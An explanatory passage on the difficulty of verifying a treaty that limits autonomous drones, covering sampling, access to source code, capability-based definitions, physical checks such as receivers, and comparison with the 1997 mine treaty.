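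The main obstacle to inspecting drones for forbidden software is that the result would be valid only for the day of the inspection. The large number of drones is a lesser problem. Inspecting all of the 200,000 or so FPV drones that Ukraine uses in a month, at ten minutes each, would take about 200 full-time inspectors. But if 1 percent carried forbidden software, a random sample of 299 would include at least one such drone 95 percent of the time.

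Inspectors would also need to read the code, but Türkiye has formally stated that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Even with access, inspectors might not be able to tell what the code is for, because the same trained network for recognising people could help a drone attack them or avoid them.

The Geneva text defines weapons by capability, which seems to help because an inspector wouldn't have to prove that anyone had used the forbidden mode. But a drone with a detector and terminal guidance already has nearly everything it needs to attack by itself, so a definition that includes what a quick update would add covers a large share of modern drones. A state can get around a definition that covers only the currently installed software by removing the forbidden version before the inspectors arrive. France and the United States both told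 the preparatory meeting that the group still had to work out how to review modified weapons.

Some physical signs would be easier to check. A drone with no antenna, like those found in Zaporizhzhia, can't receive an order to stop unless it trails a cable, so requiring a working receiver would at least ban that design. But checking for a receiver wouldn't show what a drone does after a jammer cuts the link. An army that wanted to prove good faith could store tamper-resistant logs and register a digital fingerprint of each approved software version, though neither measure would help much against an army that wanted to cheat.

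A treaty can be useful without inspections. The 1997 mine treaty has no routine inspections and relies mainly on states' own reports and the destruction of stockpiles, but violations tend to become known because mines leave recognisable injuries and fragments. Violations of a treaty limiting autonomous drones would be harder to detect, because autonomous and piloted drones cause the same wounds and the explosion usually destroys the computer that could show which kind was used.
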